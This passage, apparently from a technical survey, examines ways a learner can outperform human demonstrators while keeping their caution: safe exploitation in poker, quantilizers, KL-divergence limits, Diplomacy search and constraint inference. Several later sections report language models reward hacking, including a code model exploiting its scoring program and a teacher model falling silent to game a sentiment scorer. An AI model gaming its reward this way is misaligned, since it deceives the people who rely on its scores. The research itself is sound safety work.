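max Σ p̂(I) · [V_D(I) − V_L(I)] subject to V_L(I) ≤ V_D(I) for every I

In Coin Toss, p̂ is 60% heads and 40% tails, and the solution is to guess heads 75% of the time. The learner's average rises from −$0.20 to $0.10 per guess, which is three quarters of the improvement it would get by always guessing heads, and its exploitability stays at 0.50. If holders start playing only tails, the learner loses $0.50 per guess, the same as the demonstrator would, whereas a learner who always guessed heads would lose $1.

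Ge and colleagues also prove that the learner improves on the demonstrator by at least (1 − ε)δ against an opponent who plays perfectly once inside the subgame. Here δ is the largest reduction the learner could make at every entrance at once, and ε measures how far p̂ overstates the probability of any hand. In Coin Toss, δ is $0.25. If holders actually play heads and tails equally often, ε is 1/6, so the guaranteed improvement is about $0.21 per guess, while the actual improvement is $0.25.

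Ge and colleagues argue that the older standard, which measures safety against the game value, is too strict for large games. Any strategy a player could use there is exploitable, so they see no reason to refuse a risk no greater than the one the player already runs. This is a good argument for a standard that players can meet, but it doesn't show that the existing risk is acceptable. In Coin Toss, OX-Search keeps all of the demonstrator's 0.50 exploitability even though a guesser could remove it completely. A learner could instead reduce exploitability first, with one of the safe methods above, and then exploit opponents within the improved limit.

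The working program enforces the condition through a penalty of limited size β, so exploitability can still rise by up to the range of possible payoffs divided by β. In tests on Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, some resulting strategies broke the condition. In Leduc hold'em and a flop-only hold'em game, OX-Search stayed less exploitable than its starting strategy no matter how inaccurate p̂ was. Part of the reduction in the flop game probably came from grouping hands more finely, since the search used 400 groups per betting sequence and the starting strategy used only 200. Against weaker opponents in Leduc, OX-Search won more than the starting strategy but less than methods that allowed more exploitability.

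*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of those methods, Safe Exploitation Search (SES). SES weighs safety against exploitation and sets no fixed safety limit. It maximises α times the expected improvement under p̂ plus (1 − α) times the smallest improvement at any entrance. In Coin Toss, SES therefore chooses the 62.5% mix, which is safer than the demonstrator, when α is below 5/6. When α is above 5/6, it always guesses heads, which is much more exploitable.

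Liu and colleagues prove that

ex(σ_L) ≤ ex(σ\*) + 2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α)

as long as the denominator is positive. Here Δ is the largest gap between the opponent's entrance values under the starting strategy and under σ\*, and τ is the largest relative difference between p̂ and the probabilities under equilibrium play. Milec and colleagues point out that if τ is 1, the bound says nothing for α of 1/3 or more. At α = 0.3, the setting Ge and colleagues used for SES, the last term is already 20Δ, ten times what it is at α = 0. Because τ measures distance from equilibrium play, even a perfectly accurate model of a weak opponent can make it large. The bound is therefore loosest against the opponents most worth exploiting.

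SES did better in practice than this bound suggests. In one poker test with a slightly wrong model, raising α from 0 to 0.3 increased winnings by a fifth and lowered exploitability by 5%, but at α = 1 exploitability had nearly doubled. Liu and colleagues compared this with a search that also used the model to predict what the opponent would do inside the subgame. When set to rely most on the model, that search was 33 times as exploitable as at its safest setting, and it lost heavily to the opponent it was meant to exploit. SES and OX-Search avoid this because they use the model only to infer which hands the opponent is likely to hold.

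### A limit on the total instead of each strategy

Jeary and Turrini apply the demonstrator's floor to a whole match. Their definition of prime-safety requires the learner to get at least the starting strategy's worst-case payoff, v′, in every period. But they prove only that the expected total payoff over T games is at least T · v′.

Their most successful algorithm is Risk What You've Won in Expectation with v′ in place of the game value. In each game, the learner can choose any strategy whose worst-case payoff is at least v′ − k, where k is the running total of expected winnings above v′.

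In rock-paper-scissors, a learner who starts from the 30/40/30 demonstrator has a floor of −0.10. If its model of the opponent is weighted towards rock, the learner opens with 33/43/23. If the opponent then plays rock, the expected payoff is 0.20, which is 0.30 above the floor, so k rises to 0.30. The learner can then play 30/70/0, and a second rock raises k to 1.10, enough to play paper every time in the third game. A learner that risks nothing could never leave the equilibrium mix if its floor were the game value. But the lower floor also lets this learner lose up to 100 points on average over 1,000 games.

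Jeary and Turrini tested the algorithm on Kuhn poker with six cards instead of three. The starting strategies came from solving the game with three, four, five or all six cards and translating the result. In each match, the learner played 1,000 hands in the first seat, where even perfect play loses slightly. One opponent acted randomly throughout, and another did so for 100 hands before switching to a best response. The table gives average payoffs per hand.

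| Cards in solved game | Floor | Random opponent: start alone | Random opponent: with algorithm | Switching opponent: start alone | Switching opponent: with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.061 | 0.141 | 0.270 | −0.041 | −0.035 |
| 5 | −0.072 | 0.050 | 0.371 | −0.060 | −0.035 |
| 4 | −0.075 | 0.079 | 0.400 | −0.060 | −0.034 |
| 3 | −0.098 | 0.036 | 0.481 | −0.085 | −0.047 |

The algorithm did better than the starting strategy in every row, and no average fell below the floor. The weakest starting strategy won the most from the random opponent, probably because its low floor allowed it to exploit more boldly. The switching opponent is an easy test of safety, since the learner builds up a large allowance over 100 random hands before the danger begins.

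In a single game, a prime-safe learner may play a strategy far more exploitable than the demonstrator's, as when the rock-paper-scissors learner moves to pure paper. Adaptation safety rules this out, so it is the better fit where one bad outcome could be irreversible.

### Looking only a few moves ahead

In a very large game, even a single subgame can be too big to solve, so Milec and colleagues' 2021 version of the restricted Nash response looks only a few moves ahead. The limit on its exploitability depends on the gain, p, and errors in the estimated value of the play beyond that point, but not on a demonstrator.

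Combining restricted responses with a limited search is difficult. Re-solving and Maxmargin can stop a strategy from getting worse, but a restricted response is worse by design, and the program has to calculate by how much. In a small example by Milec and colleagues, the correct worst-case payoff was −3. The modified game used in re-solving gave −3.5, which would make the learner too cautious, and the one used in Maxmargin gave −2, which would make it too bold. The only construction they found that is always correct keeps every part of the game solved so far. Total computation then grows with the square of the game's length, which is manageable in poker but not in a long game such as Stratego.

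In the Leduc tests, SES won only slightly more than the best equilibrium strategy against the same opponent, and was almost unexploitable. In two-round rock-paper-scissors, it gained nothing. The new method exploited opponents much more, but its protection depended on the value estimates. When these were approximate and the opponent played close to equilibrium, the method's exploitability could exceed its gain.

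The 2021 method also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly beyond the point where the search stops. In 2025, Milec and colleagues replaced this assumption with the opponent model. They tested the change on a version of Battleships with one single-square ship on a two-by-two board. The opponent always fired at the top-left square last, so hiding the ship there would win every game. The older method won only 25% of games when it looked one or two opponent moves ahead, while the new one won every game looking one move ahead.

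To keep the search small, the new method lets each player choose from a short list of strategies for the rest of the game, so its protection is limited by what is on the list. In Leduc, with two strategies on the learner's list, no value of p produced an unexploitable strategy. Matching the full restricted response could require listing every sensible strategy, about 10²⁵ of them in one medium-sized version of Battleships. The largest test, on a board with more than 10⁵⁰ possible histories, checked only whether the program found the best response, so it provides no evidence about safety at that scale.

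### What a human floor would require

If the demonstrators play carelessly, a floor set at their worst case lets the learner play carelessly too. Milec and colleagues' 2021 method, with its safety setting turned off, won 1,774 mb/h from SlumBot, a strong public no-limit program. A learner whose worst case only had to be no worse than SlumBot's could therefore lose at least that much to its worst opponent, more than twice what it would lose by always folding. The professionals who played DeepStack lost 486 mb/h on average, so a floor taken from them would also be low. This kind of floor preserves whatever caution the demonstrators have, but someone still has to check how much that is.

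The condition also requires knowing V_D(I), which depends on how the demonstrator would respond to everything an opponent might do, including things no opponent has done. Unlike a program's strategy, a record of human play can't supply those responses. Brown and Sandholm faced a similar gap when an opponent made a bet that the starting strategy had no response to. In one test, treating that bet as a similar one the strategy covered left the program exploitable for 1,465 mb/h. They therefore gave up the no-worse guarantee and solved a new subgame using estimated values, which reduced exploitability to 119 mb/h.

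Even in situations that come up often, a limited record makes demonstrators look easier to exploit than they are. Suppose a demonstrator plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. After 100 games, the counts will be slightly uneven by chance, and a player who copied the observed frequencies would be exploitable by about 0.08 per game on average. A learner that took this as the demonstrator's floor could lose 0.08 more per game than the demonstrator would in the worst case.

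Assuming the worst about unrecorded situations makes this problem more serious. If the learner assumes the demonstrator would have responded badly to an unfamiliar bet, V_D(I) goes up and the learner may respond badly too. To keep a person's margin, the learner has to assume the person would have been at least as careful in those situations as they really would have been. Estimates of what an opponent could win against good play can provide that assumption, but the floor then comes from game theory rather than from the demonstrators.

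## Does staying close to human behaviour keep its caution?

A researcher can limit how far the learner's behaviour departs from the demonstrators' behaviour, instead of using the demonstrators' worst case as a floor. If people almost never do something dangerous, a learner that has to stay close to them should almost never do it either, even if nobody wrote the danger down. How much protection this gives depends heavily on how the researcher measures closeness.

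### Choosing from the best of what people do

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such method, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. It needs a distribution D, the probability that demonstrators would take each action, and a fraction q:

1. Rank the actions by how much reward the learner expects from them.
2. Keep the best ones, down to the point where they account for a fraction q of what demonstrators would do.
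3. Choose among those at random, in the same proportions as the demonstrators.

With q = 1, the learner copies the demonstrators. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always taking the best action any demonstrator might take. An action can also be a whole plan, such as a route.

Each action the learner keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all others drop to zero. (An action on the borderline ends up somewhere in between.) So the learner's probabilities Q satisfy Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

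Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The learner's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the demonstrators'. The proof works for any definition of harm, including one nobody has thought of yet. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives a tenfold limit for q = 10% and a hundredfold one for q = 1%. If demonstrators have an accident once in 100,000 attempts, a learner with q = 1% has one at most once in 1,000.

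The same limit applies if the learner draws 100 plans from the demonstrators' distribution and carries out the best one. It can have an accident only if at least one of the 100 plans would lead to one, and the chance of that is at most 100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 1,000.

A quantilizer's limit is stricter than DexDICE's rule. If careful walkers do something one day in a hundred, DexDICE's rule lets a learner do it every day, while a quantilizer with q = 10% can do it at most one day in ten.

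No other method with the same guarantee earns more expected reward. If a learner took some action more than 1/q times as often as the demonstrators, and all the harm came from that action, the harm would exceed the limit. To stay within the limit for every possible harm, a learner must take each action a with probability at most D(a)/q, where D(a) is the demonstrators' probability of taking it. It earns the most by giving the best action as much probability as this cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

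### Where the bound stops helping

The bound covers harms but not the benefits that offset them. In the rock-paper-scissors example with the 30/40/30 demonstrator and an opponent who favours rock, a learner with q = 50% plays paper 80% of the time and rock 20%. If the opponent switches to scissors every time, the demonstrator loses 40% of games and the learner loses 80%, which is the doubling the bound allows. But the demonstrator also wins 30% of games with rock, while the learner wins only 20%. The average net loss (losses minus wins) is therefore 0.10 per game for the demonstrator and 0.60 for the learner, six times as much.

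Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows when a guarantee is possible. Suppose the reward leaves out something important, and the demonstrators' average loss from the omission is at most k. If the omission can only make actions worse than they look, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected reward minus k/q. If it can make actions better or worse without limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey adds that the learner must not reduce the frequency of large benefits that demonstrators produce unnoticed.

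Carey also tested the idea on three tasks with human demonstrations and deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, when the real goal was to keep hopping. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true goal than a program that maximised the flawed reward. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 1%. In the other two, driving a car out of a valley and playing pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The pinball task had only 380 demonstrations, so a small q leaves few to learn from. These results support quantilizing as protection against a bad reward, but provide little evidence that it outperforms the demonstrators.

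Applying the rule separately at each step also weakens the bound. Suppose an accident takes three unusual moves in a row, each of which people make 1% of the time. People would then cause the accident once in a million attempts. With q = 10% at every step, the probability of each move can rise to 10%, and that of the accident to one in 1,000. Applying q = 10% once to the whole sequence would limit it to one in 100,000, but ranking whole sequences is much harder. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes an efficient algorithm for multi-step decisions. It generalises a method for repeated games that assumes the harms are independent, which is false for an accident that depends on a particular combination of moves.

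### Why a KL limit is weak for rare events

A more common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which SafeAdapt-Poker uses for its budget:

KL(π ‖ D) = Σₐ π(a) · ln[π(a)/D(a)]

Here π is the learner's policy, and the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if π and D behave identically. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that it is infinite if the learner ever does something that has zero probability under D.

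Suppose again that demonstrators have an accident with probability p = 1/100,000. The cheapest way to raise this to x, in terms of divergence, is to keep everything else in its original proportions. The divergence is then

x · ln(x/p) + (1 − x) · ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)]

With x = 0.1185, the first term is 0.1185 × ln(11,850) = 0.1185 × 9.380 = 1.1115. The second is 0.8815 × ln(0.8815) = −0.1112, if we ignore the tiny effect of 1 − p. The total is 1.000, so a budget of 1 nat lets the accident rate rise to about 12%.

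The 1% quantilizer can be much further from the demonstrators by this measure, at 4.6 nats (ln 100), yet it still limits accidents to 0.1%. A quantilizer with a divergence of 1 nat has q = 37% and limits accidents to 2.7 in 100,000.

| Demonstrators' accident rate | Most a 1% quantilizer allows | Most a 1-nat budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 7.9% |
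| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 5.9% |

Making the demonstrators a million times safer reduces the quantilizer's limit on accident probability by the same factor, but lowers the KL limit only from 22% to 5.9%. The KL formula uses the logarithm of how much more common the accident becomes, so each further tenfold drop in the demonstrators' accident rate adds only 2.3x nats to the divergence needed to reach an accident probability of x.

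A learner has no incentive to use its budget on actions that cause accidents unless its reward favours those actions. An inferred reward can favour them if it sets the penalty for a fall too low, as the cliff example showed.

Many programs subtract β times the divergence from the reward instead of setting a budget. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that does best under this penalty:

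π(a) ∝ D(a) · exp[R(a)/β]

If people take a dangerous action once in 100,000 times, its probability rises to 12% when its reward is 9.5β higher than that of every other action. But if all rewards lie between 0 and B, no action can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely as it is in human behaviour. A penalty that is strong compared with the range of rewards therefore gives the same kind of protection as a quantilizer.

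Without a limit on the reward, that protection disappears. Suppose an action with a probability of one in a billion has a mistaken reward of one million. Raising its probability to 0.1% uses only 0.013 nats of KL divergence and adds 1,000 to the average reward, while the learner behaves as before 99.9% of the time. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if very large errors in the reward are common enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured didn't appear to have such errors, so the result is more a reason for concern about future rewards than about existing ones.

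The order of the two policies in the formula also matters. As *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes, a learner with only recorded demonstrations can estimate KL(D ‖ π) but not KL(π ‖ D). KL(D ‖ π) averages over what the demonstrators do, so it is barely affected by what the learner does instead. A limit of 1 nat on KL(D ‖ π) therefore allows an accident rate of up to 63%, even if the demonstrators would never have had the accident.

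### Human-like play in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They move at the same time and usually need each other's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to work out each other's intentions from the moves. A program that has never seen people play may misread human players' intentions.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, addressed this with a search method called piKL. Each player i maximises

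uᵢ(π) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the expected score and τᵢ is a policy trained to imitate people. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without the penalty on both score and accuracy. In chess and Go, a related form of search also predicted people's moves better than imitation alone and won more than 85% of games against the imitator.

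Jacob and colleagues prove that, in the limit, piKL's divergence from the human policy is at most the highest possible reward divided by λ. A Diplomacy score is at most 1, so λ = 0.1 guarantees only a divergence of at most about 10 nats per turn. That would allow the probability of a blunder to rise from one in 100,000 to about 90%. They also prove that piKL approximates an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but this result doesn't extend to seven players.

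Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined this search with self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. Diplodocus predicts play by modelling a mixture of players, some with a high λ and others with a low one. But after the first turn, it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, once the search has settled, an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point in expected score multiplies a move's odds against an alternative by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Human habits therefore influence Diplodocus's predictions of other players much more than its own moves.

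The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a program but not which one. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid the people an hourly wage instead of offering prizes. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games and uses Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of opponents and the starting position.

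| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

An average player scores one seventh, or 14%. BRBot is an approximate best response to the imitation policy, and DORA learned from self-play without human data. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of one standard error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. The difference between Diplodocus and BRBot is clearer in matches among programs, where Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot scored 18%.

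The tournament is good evidence that modelling human habits can make a program stronger when it has to cooperate with people, but it is almost no evidence about safety margins. Nobody trained an opponent to beat Diplodocus, as researchers did with KataGo, and the results are averages. Accuracy at predicting a person's most likely move is also no evidence about moves that people make once in 100,000 turns. The human players knew a program was present but had only a few hours per game to find its weaknesses, so they could have missed even a serious one.

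The training runs show that starting from human play isn't enough to stay near it. One program that started from a human imitation policy and trained without the KL term drifted away from human moves as training went on, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted people well.

### Close to the copy, far from the person

Nobody has the demonstrators' exact probabilities, so these methods usually stay close to a model that predicts the demonstrators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail even when the model predicts them very well.

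Suppose a driver would never reverse on a motorway. After 100,000 observations, a careful predictor can't rule out reversing and might put the chance at one in 100,000. KL(driver ‖ predictor) is then about 0.00001 nats. But a learner within 1 nat of the predictor can reverse 12% of the time, which makes its divergence from the driver infinite.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem extends this to a predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the demonstrators, and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

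1. Take any program that describes the demonstrators well, and choose an event that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until that event and then pursues the learner's reward as effectively as possible. The reward and the event have short descriptions, so this adds only some number of bits, Δ.
3. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour the first. The second keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times its weight.
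4. After the event, the learner can follow the second program for the rest of its life, with a total divergence of at most about Δ bits from the predictor.

A learner can stay close to the predictor and still be dangerous if the reward is flawed and near-maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour. More data helps only by making it harder to find a simple event that has never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extraordinarily slowly.

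Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits. Following the second program with certainty then takes 693 nats. A total limit of 20 nats would rule this out, but a limit of 0.1 nats per word would allow it after about 7,000 words. Even a total limit of 1 nat lets the learner follow the program with a probability of about 0.15%. A 1% quantilizer choosing among whole plans could raise the probability from 2^(−1000) to at most 100 times that, which is still negligible. The theorem is therefore mainly a problem for KL limits.

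The theorem uses an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and it shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them. To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. Another model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the teacher was rewarded with that score. Both the student and the teacher's starting policy were Mixtral, a model trained to predict text, and the teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation.

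With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns, because after those the starting model also predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same with moderate success. A language model judge preferred the starting model's conversations to the trained teacher's 85% of the time at 10 nats and 89% at 20 nats.

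With a budget of 10 nats, a learner can make an outcome certain even if the model assigns it a probability of only one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would feature a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the learner's behaviour was probably further from people's than from the model's. That is a guess about the training data, and silence is a mild failure, but the experiment shows that a learner can use a small budget to switch into a simple pattern and then stay there using little more of it. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget.

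### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose staying close to a more pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models of a driver assign braking probabilities of 98%, 99% and 100%, and assign the rest to swerving. The imitator brakes 98% of the time, never swerves, and asks for help the other 2% of the time. Other methods fall back on a trusted baseline instead.

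If the set includes the true demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy within 1 nat of the imitator is then also within 1 nat of the demonstrator, and it can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. Requests for help also become rare over time. But the guarantee still uses KL, so it remains weak for events that are rare but possible. An accident that the demonstrator has once in 100,000 attempts could rise to 12%.

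Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a more practical, related method that combines the outputs of several models and abstains when they don't agree enough. Its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which those are, as long as the safe models overlap in what they would produce. Making the method safer requires it to abstain more often.

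In the online discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another argues that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if it took steps they would never have considered. A third replies that if past rewards are a reliable guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. These objections point to a serious limitation, and Cohen and colleagues themselves expect their approach to reach only "decently-superhuman performance".

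### KL penalties in recent language models

Experiments since 2025 mostly concern reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learning to write code exploited the scoring program 49.8% of the time when unconstrained. A strong KL penalty suppressed this, but largely by preventing learning, as the model's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues more generally that penalties on each word or word fragment curb reward hacking but restrict the model too much.

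These findings are compatible with Cohen and colleagues' finding that the limit was too loose, because a KL limit can be too loose and too strict at once. It measures how much behaviour changes, regardless of whether the change is harmful. The divergence over a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A useful improvement that shifts every word slightly, by 0.1 nats per word, adds up to 50 nats over 500 words. Switching into a simple bad pattern may take only 10 or 20 nats. A limit low enough to prevent the switch would then also prevent the improvement.

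Some researchers have therefore tried other kinds of closeness. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the model's parameters change slightly, because the learned reward tends to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty across a range of tasks. The paper also finds that periodically replacing the reference model with the current one makes rewards more accurate. However, these replacements remove any fixed limit on the probability of a rare accident. One nat of KL divergence can raise that probability from 1 in 100,000 to 12%, and a second nat, measured from the new reference, can raise it to 73%.

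In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction in which training can change the model's parameters, using directions from a run without reward hacking. In mathematical tasks, this delayed the model's use of shortcuts and preserved more of its performance. To obtain a clean run, a developer has to be able to recognise the behaviour to avoid, so the method is less suitable for preserving caution that nobody has written down.

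## Can a learner infer what the demonstrators were being careful about?

A limit on how far a learner may depart from human behaviour applies equally to dropping a precaution and to correcting a clumsy habit. A learner that could identify which habits were precautions, and what they guarded against, could keep the precautions and improve on the rest.

### The price people pay for care

People often act more carefully when something terrible could happen. Someone operating a robot, for example, may slow down when a person is near it. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) uses this extra care as evidence of how bad an accident would be.

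They built a small game on a grid of four squares by six, with a cliff along one edge. Falling off ends the game with a very large penalty. On each turn, the player chooses a direction and a level of care c. The move goes in the chosen direction with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and otherwise in a random one. Each extra level of care halves the chance of a random move and adds the same penalty as the level before.

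To see why this helps, suppose each level costs k points, a quarter of slips end in a fall, and a fall costs L points. If nothing else about a slip matters, the expected loss is

loss(c) = k · c + L · 2^(−c) / 4

Going from level c − 1 to level c is worthwhile if L, the penalty for a fall, is at least 4k · 2^c. So a player who chooses level 3 reveals that the penalty is between 32k and 64k, and one who chooses level 10 reveals that it is between 4,096k and 8,192k. Without care levels, the player can only steer away from the edge, and behaves the same way for any penalty large enough to make that worthwhile.

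For comparison, Hanslope and Aitchison tried an older method without care levels. It assumes that if an action is worse than the best one by Δ, the demonstrator takes it about e^(−βΔ) times as often, where β measures how consistently they choose. Under this assumption, unlimited data would reveal the penalty exactly. After 10,000 computer-generated games, the learned reward included the cliff but greatly underestimated the penalty. This is because 10,000 visits to the edge without a deliberate step off it show only that Δ is probably more than about 9/β. Distinguishing 9/β from 20/β would take hundreds of millions of visits.

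Given care levels, a learner could infer from 100 computer-generated games that the fall was catastrophic. It could also infer this from ten games played by one person, who held down a key for longer to move more carefully.

The comparison is confounded because the older method also used a different algorithm and a version of the game without slips. The only human player co-wrote the study, and the rewards inferred from those ten games varied considerably. More importantly, the player entered the level of care explicitly, and the learner was given the amount of risk each level removed. Hanslope and Aitchison leave it to future work to infer care from ordinary behaviour, such as the speed of a movement.

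### Mixing safe behaviours

A learner can also infer which behaviour is allowed without working out how bad an accident would be. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes CoCoRL, a method that assumes demonstrators have different goals but respect the same limits. The learner doesn't need to know those goals. For example, drivers at a junction turn different ways and prefer different speeds, but all of them keep their distance from other cars.

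Each limit ξ applies to a cost J(π), which is an average over many trips. The cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and collisions, but the learner knows neither the weights nor the limit. Suppose two drivers, π₁ and π₂, both stay within it. A learner who drives like the first on a fraction λ of trips and like the second on the rest has an average cost of

λ · J(π₁) + (1 − λ) · J(π₂) ≤ ξ

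The cost depends only on the average feature totals, so any policy with the same totals as a safe demonstrator is also within the limit. The learner can therefore use any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals, even if no demonstrator drove that way. Lindner and colleagues prove that all these policies are safe if the demonstrators were safe, even if not very skilled. They also prove that no larger set of policies has this guarantee, because any policy outside the set might break a limit consistent with all the demonstrations.

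If collisions are one of the features, the learner's collision rate can't exceed that of the riskiest demonstrator. This is stricter than a quantilizer's limit. But the learner has to estimate the feature totals from recorded trips. By Lindner and colleagues' formula, guaranteeing an estimate of the collision rate to within one in 100,000 would take more than five billion trips per demonstrator.

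The guarantee also limits how much the learner can improve. If the new goal is a weighted sum of the same features, the best policy in the set is always one of the demonstrators' own. In that case, CoCoRL is more useful for carrying caution over to a new task than for outperforming people.

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on a simulated four-way junction, with demonstrations from computer-optimised drivers. In one test, the learner saw only left and right turns and then had to go straight. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. CoCoRL stayed within the limits in both tests, and with around 200 demonstrations it also drove well. Methods that inferred a reward usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and drove too close to other cars. An idealised imitator, which replayed whichever demonstration best suited the goal, did poorly at going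 straight and broke the limits among aggressive drivers.

Some of CoCoRL's safety came from not moving. When its search found no permitted policy, the car stopped before the junction and received no reward. But Lindner and colleagues checked that every permitted policy the search found was truly safe.

Inferring a reward can fail here because some limits have no equivalent reward. Suppose people are allowed to use a cliff path on at most one day in ten, and they use it exactly that often, taking an inland path on the other days. A reward that explains why they use both paths has to make the two equally good, but under that reward, taking the cliff path every day is just as good as what they do.

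### Keeping every plausible penalty

A learner that does infer a reward can reduce the danger by keeping every reward that fits the demonstrations reasonably well. On the cliff path, each extra metre from the edge adds a minute to the walk. Suppose the learner assigns a 90% probability to a fall being as bad as losing 50 minutes, and 10% to it being as bad as losing 5,000. If it uses the more likely figure, it walks 1 metre from the edge. If it uses the average of 545, it walks at 2 metres. If it is designed to do as well as possible in all but the worst 5% of cases, it has to plan for 5,000, and it walks at 3 metres, as the demonstrators do.

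Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, apply this idea to Atari games. Their method, Bayesian REX, checks a policy as follows:

1. Train a neural network to summarise each screen s as 64 numbers, φ(s). A reward is then a set of 64 weights w, and the reward for a screen is w · φ(s).
2. Take 12 demonstrations ranked from worst to best, which give 66 pairs. Draw 200,000 sets of weights, favouring those that give the better run in each pair a higher total.
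3. Run the policy and record its average feature totals, Φ. Its predicted return under each reward is w · Φ.
4. Sort the 200,000 predictions and take the 5th percentile as a lower bound.

If the model behind the second step is right, the policy's true average return has a 95% chance of being above this bound. The table compares the bound with the average prediction and the true score.

| Policy | Average prediction | Lower bound | True score |
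|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained program | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, best partly trained program | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, program trained on the likeliest reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, a player who does nothing survives until the emulator times out after almost 100,000 steps. Many of the plausible reward functions give a small bonus for each step, so doing nothing has the highest predicted return on average. Its lower bound is poor, however, because other plausible reward functions give a small penalty for each step, which adds up over such a long game.

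But in Breakout, the lower bound ranks the best policy last. The best demonstration scored only 32 and never reached the top layers of bricks, so the learner couldn't rule out that hitting those bricks was bad. The researchers then added one run from the best policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one do-nothing run, ranked below them. This raised the lower bound for the best policy to 289.1 and reduced the one for doing nothing to −13.5.

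So a low bound can mean that a policy is dangerous or only that it is unfamiliar, and someone has to examine the policy to find out which. The bound also covers only uncertainty about the reward. Each prediction averages over runs, so a rare disaster may hardly affect it.

### Better on every count

Two other methods aim to outperform demonstrators without determining how much each danger matters. They require a list of features and, for each feature, whether more or less of it is better, such as more speed or fewer collisions.

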